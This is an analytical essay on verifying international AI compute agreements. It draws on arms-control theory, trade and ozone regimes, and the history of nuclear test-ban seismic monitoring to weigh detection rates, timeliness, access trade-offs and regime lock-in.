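Both calculations consider only whether a violation is detected, but when it is detected matters too. Avenhaus and Krieger (2011), in *Unannounced Interim Inspections*, model a nuclear site that receives two surprise inspections a year, followed by a stocktaking that always exposes any violation. An operator that cheats gains more each day the violation goes undetected, and eventually incurs a fixed penalty. If false alarms are ignored, the operator complies when the penalty is at least the gain from a full year of cheating divided by 3 − 2β, where β is the chance that an inspection misses the violation.

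With 30% detection per inspection, the penalty must cancel out seven and a half months of illegal gains. With 90% detection, it must cancel out a little over four months. Even flawless inspections would require a penalty that cancels out four months of gains, because the operator can profit between visits. Avenhaus and Krieger conclude that planners can ignore false alarms when choosing inspection dates. That is reasonable at a nuclear site where staff can explain a discrepancy, but two rival governments may find it much harder to resolve an alarm about a secret training run.

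AI training probably fits this model badly because most of the gain comes at the end. An inspector may deny the developer nearly all of that gain by stopping a training run a week before it finishes, but almost none by arriving a week after. Daley (2026) says in *Proving the Negative* that such late detection provides information but no warning.

*Timely inspection and deterrence* (2001) calls the longest delay that still serves an agreement's purpose the "critical time". In a presentation for an International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) conference, Krieger gives an untimely inspection the same score as one that detects nothing. On that scoring, an annual audit of the logs would usually fail, however accurate it was. If a training run took three months and the audit fell on a random day of the year, inspectors would have only a one-in-four chance of finding the run before it finished. If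 the audit fell on the same date each year, the developer could start the run the day after, and inspectors would have no chance of finding it in time.

Late detection still has some value, because other states can punish the violator and may find its methods easier to spot next time. But they may be less willing to impose the full loss on a state that has become more powerful by cheating, so L can shrink as the violator secures G.

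New Paradigms Forum's *FMCT Verification* recounts that Paul Nitze, who negotiated nuclear treaties for the United States in the 1980s, called verification effective if it revealed any militarily significant violation in time to deny the other side the benefit. Secretary of State James Baker later added that it should reveal patterns of marginal violations. This standard does not require certainty, as New Paradigms Forum's *Challenges of Knowing and Not Knowing* points out, but it leaves little room for error when the aim is to stop a state from getting nuclear weapons at all. To judge an AI check by this standard, someone would first have to decide how large a secret training run must be to count as significant.

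### Coe and Vaynman's trade-off

More access would improve both detection and timeliness, but even states that want an agreement often refuse to grant it. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) explains this with a model in which one state may arm in secret and the other watches for signs of it. As in the examples above, the watching state can miss a violation but never detects one that didn't happen. The state that may arm decides whether to allow monitoring. If it does, its rival is more likely to detect cheating but may also learn things that would help in a war or an arms race.

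Monitoring must reveal enough to deter cheating, which sets a minimum level of openness. It must also be safe enough for the inspected state, which sets a maximum, because beyond some point the other side would gain more by exploiting what it has learned than by keeping the deal. If the minimum is above the maximum, no agreement is possible. Suppose deterrence requires 50% detection, but the most access the inspected state can safely allow gives only 30%. More goodwill would not solve this, but a sensor that achieved 50% detection without exposing anything more would.

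Coe and Vaynman find that without this conflict, the two states can always agree on some level of monitoring, and it never has to be perfect. The conflict gets worse when the limited item is small, quick to build, or hard to tell from civilian equipment, and when it is kept next to other secrets. It also depends on how much the rule allows. A limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a complete ban, because one hidden weapon matters less to a state that already has a hundred.

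Coe and Vaynman support the theory with cases from three periods. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships without any inspections, because spies and newspapers could follow a ship that took years to build in the open. Limits on aircraft and armies would have required inspections. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have revealed how low its military stocks had fallen, which the head of its navy called "the bareness of the cupboard". Because Coe and Vaynman chose the cases, the cases cannot show how often the trade-off prevents agreement. But officials' papers show that the trade-off worried them, which is better evidence than the absence of a treaty alone.

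AI data centres resemble warships in some ways and aircraft in others. Outsiders can find many of them because they are large and use a lot of electricity, but the same chips may run work for a chatbot company in the morning and an intelligence agency in the afternoon. Harack and colleagues call the trade-off between transparency and security the central political challenge for some of the AI agreements they study. Coe and Vaynman suggest that a third party could help by seeing everything and revealing only whether the state had complied. But a rival may infiltrate the third party, as the United States reportedly did with UN inspection teams in Iraq.

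### Does limited access ease suspicion or create it?

Daley, the chief AI officer of Canada's Western University, thinks this trade-off can reinforce itself in AI. He considers a treaty requiring the United States and China to declare large training runs in advance. A state that fears spying restricts the data it hands over. That leaves more doubt about whether it is complying, and politicians and officials in the other country use that doubt to demand a higher standard of proof. Meeting that standard takes more intrusive monitoring, which makes the fear of spying worse.

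Better technology does not necessarily break the loop. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) argues that tools for monitoring an agreement can also make espionage more effective, which makes transparency riskier. Daley adds that AI could extract secrets from harmless-looking compliance data. For example, a series of summary reports might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments. A state also has to consider what its rival's future systems could infer from data stored today.

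Daley bases the political part of the loop, the demand for a higher standard, on Nancy Gallagher's work. Gallagher (1990), in *The politics of verification and the control of nuclear tests, 1945-1980*, argues that judging whether another state is cooperating is itself a political problem. Evidence that a check detects 30% of violations doesn't settle whether a government should accept missing the other 70%. The rival numbers of inspections proposed in 1963 were judgements of this kind. Gallagher also finds that opponents of significant arms control tried to block it by making the real difficulties of designing verification worse, so a demand for more certainty may come from someone who would not be satisfied by any amount.

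Daley's argument, if correct, counts against weak verification, because limited access is one thing that makes a check weak. Historical evidence supports the argument in some cases but not in others.

Iraq in the 1990s is a good example of this loop. Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam Hussein obstructed inspections of his palaces and security service because what the inspectors learned could expose him to attack, at a time when the United States was trying to have him overthrown. Iraq had hidden a nuclear programme before, and senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign that it was hiding weapons again, although it had suspended its programmes by 1996.

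Bayes' rule shows how such a mistake can happen. Suppose again that the initial chance of a violation is 20%, and that a cheating state would refuse an inspection 90% of the time. If compliant states refuse only 5% of the time, a refusal raises the chance of a violation to 82%. But if a compliant state with other secrets to protect would refuse 80% of the time, the chance rises only to 22%. An observer who doesn't know about those other secrets could therefore treat a refusal as strong evidence of a violation when it is almost no evidence.

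In negotiating the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, by contrast, the United States first proposed inspections at any time and in any place, then realised that it could not accept them at its own sites. In the second round of talks it proposed access to a single production facility, with a sensor that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the design of the permitted ones. American officials understood that the Soviet Union could hide some violations. Narrower access made the agreement possible, although Soviet leaders had also concluded by then that their military's resistance to inspection came more from bureaucracy and incompetence than from real secrets.

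How the limits on access come about seems to matter most. In the missile treaty, both governments settled beforehand where inspectors could go and judged that the remaining chance of detection was good enough. Keeping inspectors out of a place the treaty excludes is not evidence of cheating, because an honest state does it too. In Iraq, the limits appeared visit by visit, during a dispute over whether Iraq was lying. Two cases cannot establish a rule, but they suggest that an AI agreement should list its exclusions at the start and give inspectors another way to resolve doubts about excluded places.

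The inspected state also needs to get something in return. According to SIPRI, Soviet officials in the early Cold War saw inspection without disarmament as little better than espionage, while the Americans thought promises to disarm were empty without adequate control. A first AI regime with broad inspections and hardly any restraint on either side would raise the Soviet objection again. Daley's treaty is open to the same objection because it requires only warning and lets development continue.

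Daley's loop is a real danger but not inevitable, because talks about access can sometimes reduce suspicion. The United States and the Soviet Union renegotiated the verification of two nuclear testing treaties from 1982 to 1990. Van Der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The politics of verification*, report that the process produced new procedures and changed attitudes towards Soviet compliance, but also showed how people could misuse technical arguments for political ends.

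### Publishing what the check would miss

A supporter of weak verification can reply that inspectors could prevent false assurance by publishing what they are likely to miss. An official who knows that the detection rate is 30% can work out that a clean report reduces a 20% risk to 14.9%. That reduction of about a quarter is modest but worth having, and it should not mislead anyone.

Finding the detection probability is the hard part. Testers could stage violations and count how many the inspectors find. If the inspectors found six out of 20, the best estimate would be 30%, but a 95% confidence interval would run from about 12% to 54%. A clean report would then leave a risk of between 10% and 18%. The tests would also cover only the methods of cheating that the testers had thought of, so the published figure should come with a list of what the tests left out.

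Daley proposes rules for these tests. The parties would agree in advance on which kinds of cheating to simulate, disclose who paid for the work and have others repeat it. A panel trusted by both sides would handle the sensitive parts. It would keep its methods secret but release its conclusions and their range of uncertainty. Daley also wants new demands for access to be based on tested evidence, so that opponents cannot stop an agreement merely by imagining another way to cheat. He expects these measures to slow the loop but not break it, and says they will fail if the parties do not trust the panel.

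Publishing detection rates can weaken deterrence, a drawback that the reply tends to leave out. Suppose a state would gain 10 units by cheating undetected and lose 15 if caught, so that deterring it requires a 40% chance of detection. If the state fears that the chance is 50%, reading that it is 30% would make cheating seem worthwhile. A regime that relied on states overestimating detection would be fragile anyway, since a determined state can test the inspections itself. But publishing a range for each broad type of violation, without saying which sites or methods are easiest to exploit, would reveal less.

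Officials would have to limit themselves to saying that inspectors found no violation at the declared sites, and that the inspection had roughly a 30% chance of finding a violation of a stated size within a month. This would not show that the rival was complying, and officials could not count five clean reports as five separate pieces of evidence without showing that the inspections fail independently. They would also have to keep paying for intelligence on undeclared sites, even though a run of clean reports would make cuts easier to justify. Finally, they would have to decide before seeing the results how much remaining risk they could accept, because a minister who has staked her reputation on an agreement is likely to accept too much risk afterwards.

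The Cold War debate over verification is a discouraging precedent. *Politics of verification* describes supporters of arms control who boasted that satellites could read Soviet licence plates, and opponents who presented long lists of violations and terrifying scenarios. Both sides exaggerated, and because nearly all the relevant information was secret, the public had few facts to judge them by. Published detection limits would give people some of those facts. Voters and legislators would still have to accept an agreement whose inspectors admit that they would miss most violations. They would have to do so without concluding that the inspections are useless or that the admission is only a formality.

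## Why a weak regime may grow stronger or stay weak

Officials who admit that their inspectors would miss most violations usually say the checks will improve. Whether they do depends partly on how a weak regime changes the people who run it and live under it. Staff gain skills, companies install equipment, and governments get used to the rules. Each change can make a stronger regime easier to build, but can also make the existing one harder to replace.

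The political scientist Paul Pierson explains why in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000). He borrows the economic idea of increasing returns, which means that each step along a path makes the next step along the same path more attractive. The economist Brian Arthur had traced this to four causes: high set-up costs reward people for sticking with one option, people get better at using it with practice, it becomes more useful as others adopt it, and people back whatever they expect to win. Pierson argues that all four apply to political institutions.

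Learning is a reason to start with a weak regime, but it also partly explains lock-in. Inspectors who have counted chips for five years are good at it. Their skill helps a stronger regime that still needs chips counted, but it also makes any unfamiliar method look harder by comparison.

### What growth requires

Inspectors learn most when the early work resembles the later work. Under almost any stronger regime, they will need to know how to negotiate entry to a data centre, protect the host's secrets and settle disputed readings. Checking serial numbers prepares them less well for examining logs or rerunning a training job. They might therefore learn more from examining a small sample of logs at a few low-stakes sites than from counting every chip in the country. The inspectorate also has to keep its staff, which will be hard if AI companies offer them better pay.

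Failures provide evidence only if somebody discovers them, whether through staged tests, intelligence, whistleblowers or luck. The news must then reach people who are able and willing to change the rules.

Two pollution agreements show that visible failure is not enough to strengthen a weak regime. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, recount that governments tried from 1954 to limit the oil that tankers discharged at sea, but tankers discharged three to 30 times the legal limit, or more. In 1978 governments switched to requiring tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water. Inspectors could check for the tanks in port, and the authorities could detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. Compliance became almost perfect. The members of the Mediterranean Plan, by contrast, had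 reached consensus by dropping any meaningful limits on dumping, and the plan stayed weak even as pollution got worse.

The tanker regime took 24 years to improve, and it improved by adopting a rule that was easier to check rather than by checking compliance with the old rule more closely. An AI agreement might similarly replace a rule about what chips compute with one about how they are connected, if inspectors could see the connections.

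A permanent inspectorate has its own reasons to seek more money and wider powers, and it can have proposals ready when governments become interested. To strengthen the regime, it needs the right to propose changes and funders whose interests those changes would not harm. Otherwise it may use a larger budget to do twice as many chip counts instead of seeking wider powers. Even a successful body usually needs its members to grant it new powers. For example, as European integration deepened, the member states chose to strengthen the European Court of Justice's power to monitor and punish violations.

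Governments may also accept more access as its drawbacks shrink, especially the risk to secrets. Baker suggests that a limited regime lets states learn, when less is at stake, that they can tolerate a method's drawbacks. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before inspections of long-range ones. For this to work in AI, early inspections would have to reveal little secret information, and the host would have to be able to confirm that. A single serious leak could make governments less willing to grant access than they were at the start.

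### What keeps a weak standard in place

If every party must consent to an amendment, any party that benefits from a gap can keep it open. Under GATT, the post-war trade agreement, a government that lost a dispute could veto the ruling against it. Members used sanctions only once under GATT. In the 1990s the World Trade Organization (WTO) reversed the rule, so that a ruling took effect unless every member agreed to reject it. Governments accepted the new rule as part of a much larger bargain on trade, and Downs and colleagues think the bargain's deeper commitments would have been impossible without that rule.

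Parties can therefore abandon consensus rules when they badly want something else. But efforts to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention stalled, and the WTO's reform proved fragile. The WTO's appeals body stopped working in 2019 after the United States blocked new judges, so a losing government could again hold up a ruling by appealing.

Past investment also makes the existing standard harder to replace. Pierson points out that earlier investments often continue to bring benefits, while a better alternative would require large new ones. Past investment can therefore matter even to people who follow economists' advice to ignore money they cannot recover. Suppose that replacing chip counts with network monitors costs 10 units immediately and brings benefits worth 3 units a year. The change is clearly worthwhile over ten years, but a minister who expects to leave office in two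 years would see only 6 units of benefit for the 10 spent.

Companies can depend on a particular rule too. Harack and colleagues note that Nvidia designed new chips for the Chinese market after the United States restricted its sales there. They expect companies to resist verification by lobbying, moving their supply chains and adjusting product standards to avoid the requirements. A firm that has designed a product around a threshold will lose money if the threshold moves. Firms that sell seals, chip counters or the audits that some new AI laws require could similarly have a financial interest in keeping their current methods in use.

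Finally, leaders may believe that they have solved the problem. Pierson cites research showing that people in complicated situations tend to absorb information that fits their existing picture and filter out the rest. A series of clean reports fits the picture of a working agreement. Leaders who see the gap may still leave it to their successors. In 1981 David Stockman, Reagan's budget director, refused to address Social Security's long-term finances because he did not want to waste political capital on "some other guy's problem" in 2010.

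But some resistance to change is useful. A government will hesitate to open its data centres if its rivals can vote a year later to demand its source code. Baker adds that negotiators of nuclear safeguards worried that flexible rules could be used to weaken the system. Rules that are hard to change protect a strong standard as well as a weak one, so the standard the parties adopt first matters a great deal.

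### High compliance with shallow commitments

A weak regime may look successful because it requires very little. Downs and colleagues make this argument against scholars they call the managerial school, who had found that states generally comply with treaties even though enforcement plays little part. Downs and colleagues compare judging treaties by compliance to judging school orchestras by their wrong notes. An orchestra that has cut its rehearsals may make few mistakes because it has switched to easier pieces.

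One way to measure the depth of a treaty is by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. In one model, two countries would each charge 100% tariffs if they had no agreement. If they agree to cut tariffs by 5%, each can deter cheating by threatening to suspend the deal for two periods. With deeper cuts, the gain from cheating rises faster than the benefit of the deal, so the punishment has to last longer. Even the threat of ending cooperation forever can support a cut of only about 37%. The exact numbers depend on the model's assumptions, but the same problem arises wherever deeper commitments make cheating more profitable.

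Arms control provides some support for this argument. SALT II, a US–Soviet agreement of 1979, allowed the two sides to increase their nuclear weapons by 50 to 70%, roughly as they had already planned. The interwar Washington naval treaty was much more ambitious and had far more violations. The later missile treaties are harder to fit into the argument because they made deep cuts with little formal enforcement. Downs and colleagues reply that the Soviet political system was changing so much that nobody can say what the Soviet Union would have done without those treaties.

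The managerial school replies that states break rules mostly because the rules are ambiguous, because they lack the capacity to comply, or because circumstances change. It recommends clearer rules, technical help and more transparency instead of punishment. If this is right, even a weak AI regime could improve compliance by settling definitions and training officials. But the explanation fits some cases badly, because many of the worst violators of fishing agreements were developed states that could have monitored their catches if they had wanted to.

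Three years of perfect compliance with an AI rule that nobody wanted to break would reveal little about how well inspectors could enforce a stricter one. Downs and colleagues accept that cooperation may begin with easy commitments, but they expect further progress to require agreements that states have much stronger reasons to break.

### Starting with a small, demanding group

If broad agreements tend to be shallow, one solution is to begin with fewer members. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998), in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*, argue that founders can admit states in sequence according to their preferences. The states that want the most cooperation can set the standard first, and more reluctant states then decide whether to join on those terms, so lock-in favours depth. Downs and colleagues find that this order can greatly reduce the trade-off between breadth and depth, and they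 test the idea on the European Union and 20 environmental agreements.

*A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?* finds a similar pattern in world trade. GATT and the WTO had their largest effects when they had the fewest members, and the effects shrank until they were statistically insignificant as more countries joined. This is consistent with a trade-off but does not prove one, since later members may have differed from earlier ones in other ways.

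Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, shows that the trade-off between broad membership and deep commitments is not general, because it depends on assuming that all members must set their policies at the same level. If members can take on different duties, a reluctant state can join without lowering the standard for everyone else. AI agreements could set different duties for countries with few advanced chips, but the United States and China would probably each insist that the other accept equal inspections.

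The United States and China also limit how far an AI regime can copy the 1998 strategy. A small group of enthusiastic states could adopt demanding inspections, but if it excluded either rival, the other would not learn what the excluded country was doing. The group could still develop procedures and show that its inspections had not leaked secrets. Alternatively, the two rivals could found the regime themselves, although they are not the states most eager to be inspected. They might then start by giving inspectors deep access to a few data centres and add more sites later.

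### From the Vienna Convention to the Montreal Protocol

The best-known case of a weak agreement growing stronger is the protection of the ozone layer. In the 1985 Vienna Convention, governments promised to cooperate on research and exchange information, but they left limits on particular chemicals to later agreements called protocols. The 1987 Montreal Protocol required industrial countries to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) by the end of the century, and revisions in 1990 and 1992 turned this into a near-complete phase-out by 1996.

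The protocol's rules made it easier to tighten. A two-thirds majority, subject to further conditions, could speed up cuts in chemicals already on the list, and the change bound every party without new ratification. Adding new chemicals still required ratification.

Downs and colleagues nevertheless cite the original protocol as an example of shallow cooperation. Most of the cuts in emissions came before ratification, and two economists they quote concluded that the protocol merely codified cuts that polluters were already willing to make. This weakens the first-step argument less than it may seem to, because that argument expects the first commitment to be modest. The protocol also began with a large group in economic terms. Gilligan notes that its first members, 29 states and the European Community, accounted for 82% of world CFC consumption.

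It is less clear how much credit the Vienna Convention deserves. Scientists announced the discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole two months after governments signed the convention, and chemical companies then developed substitutes for CFCs. Governments might have acted without the convention, though perhaps more slowly. The case is also better evidence of how commitments grow than of how verification does, because governments mostly reported their own production and consumption. Self-reporting would be much riskier for an AI rule if a government could gain a lasting military advantage by breaking it.

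### What happens to a fixed compute limit

A weak AI standard can become weaker even if nobody changes or breaks it. Suppose two countries ban training runs that use more than a fixed amount of compute. As researchers find better training methods, a developer can get the same result with less compute. Effective compute accounts for this improvement. It is the amount of compute a developer would have needed for the same result with the methods available when the agreement began.

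Estimates of this progress are very uncertain, with gains of 3x and 6x a year both plausible, and the rate may vary with the task and the size of the model. The table shows what each rate would mean for a run exactly at the limit. It also shows how many chips a developer would need to repeat a run that originally took 10,000, using the same type of chip for the same length of time.

| Years since the limit was set | Effective compute at 3x a year | Effective compute at 6x a year | Chips needed at 3x | Chips needed at 6x |
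|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1x | 1x | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 3x | 6x | 3,333 | 1,667 |
| 2 | 9x | 36x | 1,111 | 278 |
| 3 | 27x | 216x | 370 | 46 |

After two years, a legal training run would have 9 to 36 times the effective compute that the negotiators meant to allow, and inspectors could still report full compliance throughout. These figures leave out the extra compute a developer uses when running the finished model, which can also improve its answers.

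Developers would meanwhile give up more by obeying the limit. If they started at the limit and would otherwise have quadrupled their training compute each year, after two years the agreement would hold them to a sixteenth of what they would have used. By the measure of Downs and colleagues, the commitment would be deeper than at the start, even though it offered less protection. A 30% chance of detection that deterred cheating at first might no longer be enough.

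Baker recommends lowering such thresholds as methods improve. But a lower limit is harder to verify, because inspectors would have to find a secret project with 278 chips instead of one with 10,000. If their tools and access did not improve at the same pace, the chance of detecting a violation would fall as the rule became stricter.

### Design remedies

An expiry date can prevent lock-in by forcing the parties to decide whether to renew the agreement. But a party that dislikes inspections could simply wait for that date and refuse to renew. Negotiators could reduce this risk by letting only the technical standard expire, while keeping the inspectorate and its right of entry. Inspectors would then still have access while governments argued about what they should measure.

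Scheduled reviews are safer, but they have to be frequent enough to keep up with the technology. The Montreal Protocol requires a scientific assessment at least every four years. In that time, effective compute at a fixed AI limit would rise 81-fold if it grew 3x a year and 1,296-fold if it grew 6x a year, so an AI agreement would need reviews at least once a year. If reviews are decided by consensus, each party also keeps its veto.

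Automatic threshold changes avoid the veto but rely on a good forecast. A formula that cut the limit by two-thirds each year would offset a 3x annual gain. If the true gain were 6x, a legal run would have four times the intended effective compute after two years. If it were 2x, the limit would by then be more than twice as strict as intended. A formula with an annual correction would be better than either alone, provided the formula still applied when the parties could not agree on a correction.

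Publishing failure rates would let legislators and outside researchers see when inspectors were falling behind. But an inspectorate that expects a bad result to cost it money has a reason to set itself easy tests, and governments can ignore a published figure. Linking the figure to an automatic response agreed in advance would make it harder to ignore. For example, if inspectors found fewer than half of the staged violations two years running, they could automatically gain access to activity logs unless both governments voted against it. This would apply the WTO's reverse consensus rule to verification. An independent body would have to run the tests, because inspectors who wanted the logs could otherwise fail on purpose.

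Harack and colleagues suggest gentler ways to increase access over time. With cryptographic escrow, a state commits digitally to information such as a list of its sites, without revealing it. When the state later reveals part of the list, the other side can check that it matches the original. The delay before disclosure could shrink from a year to a month as confidence grows. The original list could still be false, so the other side needs to be able to open some entries early, either at random or of its own choosing. States could also exempt a few sites at first and reduce that number over time, although the exemptions might reveal how much of their compute was military.

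Expiry dates and ordinary reviews postpone the hardest decisions until companies and officials have adapted to the weak standard. Negotiators who use triggers or gradual schedules must make those decisions at the start, so these mechanisms are more promising against lock-in but harder to agree on. They also cannot make a government accept access it considers dangerous. If the third step of a schedule would expose its military work, a government may comply with the first two and withdraw before the third. Negotiators would therefore need to settle what a party loses by leaving as well as what inspectors gain at each step.

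## Nuclear test monitoring, 1958 to 1996

Governments negotiated over a complete ban on nuclear tests for almost four decades, and until 1996 they agreed only on partial bans. Over the same period, seismologists went from having records of a single underground nuclear explosion to running a worldwide monitoring network. This history is closer to the AI case than the ozone agreements are, because much of the dispute was about verification. Research funding, joint trials and treaties also came at different times, which makes it easier to tell what each contributed.

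### The Geneva experts

On 1 July 1958 scientists from East and West met in Geneva to work out how to detect violations of a test ban. Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, recount that the experts soon agreed on how to detect tests in the air and under water. Tests deep underground were much harder to detect, because the only signals to escape would be seismic waves, which earthquakes also produce. The experts had data from just one underground nuclear explosion, the American Rainier test of 1957, which released energy equal to 1,700 tons of TNT (a yield of 1.7 kilotons). About ten earthquakes a day produce seismic waves of similar size.

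The delegations proposed very different networks.

| Proposal | Size of network | Expected performance underground |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet | 100 to 110 posts | No figure; the Soviets thought existing earthquake stations would do |
| American | About 650 stations | Identify 90% of events equivalent to 1 kiloton or more |
| British | 160 to 170 land posts and ten ships | Identify 90% of events equivalent to 5 kilotons or more |

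In August the experts recommended a system based on the British plan, with about ten seismographs at each post. Inspectors would have to visit the sites of the larger events that the network could not identify. Soviet experts expected 20 such events a year and American experts 100. The conference did not settle who could order a visit. Western delegates wanted an inspection after every suspicious event, while the Soviets wanted a control commission to decide each case, with each member able to veto an inspection.

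American confidence in the plan lasted less than five months. In October 1958 the United States conducted the Hardtack II tests in Nevada, and in January its negotiators told the Soviets that the results suggested the Geneva network would be far weaker than the experts had thought. It would reach 90% identification only at about 20 kilotons, and the number of earthquakes that might resemble an explosion of a given size was 10 to 15 times the experts' estimate. Carl Romney, a US Air Force seismologist, told Congress that in the Soviet Union and China alone, 100 to 500 earthquakes a year would be indistinguishable from 5-kiloton explosions.

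James Fisk, who had led the American experts, told senior officials that the new data were considerably more reliable than Rainier's, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group*. But only two of the eight underground explosions in the series had produced seismic data good enough to assess the network. The State Department's *Report of the Panel on Seismic Improvement*, by a panel under Lloyd Berkner that was looking for ways to strengthen the network, acknowledged the limitations of so small a sample.

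Romney's estimate was badly wrong. By the early 1970s it was clear that the true number of such earthquakes was about zero a year. Richards and Zavales trace the error to three assumptions:

- He put the number of earthquakes of magnitude 4 or more at 20,000 a year worldwide, when it is about 7,500.
- He thought the Geneva network could work reliably only down to a magnitude of 4 to 4.5, when it could probably have reached 3 to 3.5.
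- He took a magnitude of 4.75 to mean an explosion of about 19 kilotons, when it later turned out to mean about 10 in Nevada and only 2.5 at the main Soviet test site.

All three mistakes made monitoring look worse than it was. An immature tool can give false assurance, but officials can also trust it too little and give up an agreement they could have verified.

The Soviets and the Americans each rejected evidence from the other. Soviet delegates refused to consider the Hardtack data because the Americans had not used the model of seismograph the experts had specified. In 1960 the Soviets reported that 660 tons of TNT had produced waves as strong as a 5-kiloton explosion would under Rainier's conditions. This was an early hint that the same yield could produce different magnitudes in different places, but the American physicist Albert Latter rejected the report because it lacked supporting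 details.

### Telling an explosion from an earthquake

The Geneva experts relied on the P-wave, the fastest seismic wave, to tell explosions from earthquakes. An explosion pushes outwards in every direction, so the ground at every distant station should first move up, whereas an earthquake should make it move down first at some stations. In practice the wave often emerges gradually from background noise, so nobody can be sure which way the ground moved first.

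Location and depth were more useful. An event far out at sea or deeper than anyone can drill is almost certainly an earthquake. Seismologists later found that they could recognise 90% of events of magnitude 4.5 and above as earthquakes because the events were more than 30 kilometres deep or more than 25 kilometres offshore.

The remaining 10% required measuring a second kind of wave, which spreads along the Earth's surface. Explosions produce only weak surface waves. A 1963 study of more than 100 earthquakes and 35 explosions found that most of the earthquakes produced surface waves 5 to 10 times larger than the largest from explosions whose other waves were the same size. Seismologists could reliably tell earthquakes from explosions by measuring both the surface wave and the P-wave, but they discovered this too late to affect the negotiations of 1958 to 1963.

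Deliberate concealment was a separate problem. In 1959 Latter calculated that setting off an explosion in a large enough underground cavity could weaken its signal by a factor of up to 300. Berkner's panel thought a tenfold reduction in apparent yield was more likely. American trials with chemical explosives in 1960 supported the principle but suggested a factor below 300. The United States budgeted $3.2 million for a cavity for a small muffled nuclear test, but by 1965 it had spent more than that without starting construction.

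Soviet delegates asked why a country that was serious about a ban would spend money on ways to get around it. Latter had shown that muffling was possible in principle, but not what it would cost or how likely a cheater was to be caught. In 1963 Romney was still telling Congress that muffling could weaken signals by a factor of 200.

### Three inspections or seven

The United States at first wanted about 20 inspections a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviet Union offered three. By early 1963 President Kennedy was asking for eight to ten, and Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, was offering two to three. War on the Rocks gives the final positions as seven and three, but Richards and Zavales report those numbers for a related dispute over how many sealed automatic seismic stations the Soviet Union would accept.

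By August 1962, better earthquake records had led American officials to lower their estimate of unidentified events of magnitude 4.75 or more in the Soviet Union to 10 to 15 a year. The table shows the chance that inspectors would find at least one violation if there were 12 such events in a year, they chose sites at random, and a visit always exposed a test.

| Secret tests among the 12 events | Three inspections | Seven inspections |
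|---|---|---|
| One | 25% | 58% |
| Two | 45% | 85% |

Real inspectors would have chosen the most suspicious events, which would have improved their odds of catching a secret test, but they might also have searched the right area and found nothing. On these assumptions, seven inspections were clearly better than three, though even three would have made repeated secret tests risky. How much risk of missing a test to accept was a political judgement, and Gallagher argues that the same is true of verification generally.

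*Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) attributes the failure to reach a complete ban to the disagreement over inspections. That may give too much weight to the number of inspections. Richards and Zavales think that even if the two leaders had agreed on a number, the treaty would probably have lacked enough support in Congress to be ratified.

The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify. The treaty had no verification provisions, so each country relied on its own intelligence and sensors.

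The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout, but it hardly slowed the development of weapons. Over the next three decades, six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests, about one a week. Negotiators did not return to in-country monitoring and inspections for a complete ban until 1994, apart from a short attempt in the late 1970s. This looks like lock-in, probably in part because fallout had been the main public argument for a ban. Once testing moved underground, governments faced less pressure to stop it.

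The treaty helped monitoring in two ways. America's military chiefs supported it on condition that the government improved its ability to detect violations and kept up a large underground test programme. The treaty also pushed explosions underground, which gave seismologists hundreds of signals to study.

### What Project Vela bought

Most of the capacity to study those signals came from Project Vela, a research programme that the US Department of Defense started in September 1959 on the advice of Berkner's panel. Vela began before the Partial Test Ban Treaty, so the treaty cannot have caused it. It began because American officials were unconvinced by the Geneva network and wanted to learn about Soviet weapons.

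Before 1960, American seismology received about $0.7 million a year in national support. Berkner's panel recommended about $18 million a year, and the government spent roughly that much. The National Research Council's *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997) puts the programme's spending on seismology before 1970 at $202 million. The annual budgets it lists for 1970 to 1987 add up to another $262 million, not adjusted for inflation.

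The best-known product was a worldwide network of standard seismographs. Richards and Zavales put it at about 125 stations, while *The Genesis of the Global Seismographic Network* gives a peak of about 115 in the early 1970s, spread across most of the non-communist world. Before the network, seismic data was mostly kept on paper records that rarely left the institution that owned them. With standard instruments, researchers could compare an event's signals between stations. Six of the new stations detected the first Soviet underground test in October 1961. The network's records also helped establish the theory of plate tectonics.

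Vela researchers found that placing seismometers in deep boreholes improved the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of five to ten. They also corrected an overestimate of the number of shallow Soviet earthquakes. By the late 1960s monitoring had reached the standard the United States had wanted in 1963, although the network still needed more stations to cover Europe and Asia well.

Vela is strong evidence that research can build verification capacity without a verification regime. But American seismologists could study Soviet tests without Soviet permission, because underground explosions send waves across borders. AI researchers lack this advantage because a training run produces no comparable signal.

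### The Threshold Test Ban Treaty

In July 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Van Der Vink and Paine recount how the two governments arrived at this limit. The head of the US arms control agency had recommended 75 kilotons, and President Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow. Secretary of State Kissinger then raised the American offer to 150 because the defence secretary would accept nothing lower. Seismic stations outside the testing country could have monitored all three limits.

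The treaty took effect in 1976, which gave both countries almost two years to test larger warheads first. It was shallow in the sense that Downs and colleagues use, since it required few concessions that the two militaries were unwilling to make.

To improve verification, the Threshold Test Ban Treaty required the United States and the Soviet Union to exchange geological data and the yields of two past tests from each distinct testing area once it was ratified. The United States did not ratify it. President Carter withdrew it from the Senate because he wanted a complete ban and feared that opponents would use the vote to attach conditions that made one harder to achieve. Some senators opposed ratification because they doubted that anyone could measure Soviet tests accurately, although ratification would have supplied the data to do so. Both countries said they were observing the treaty's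 limit, but they did not exchange the data until 1988.

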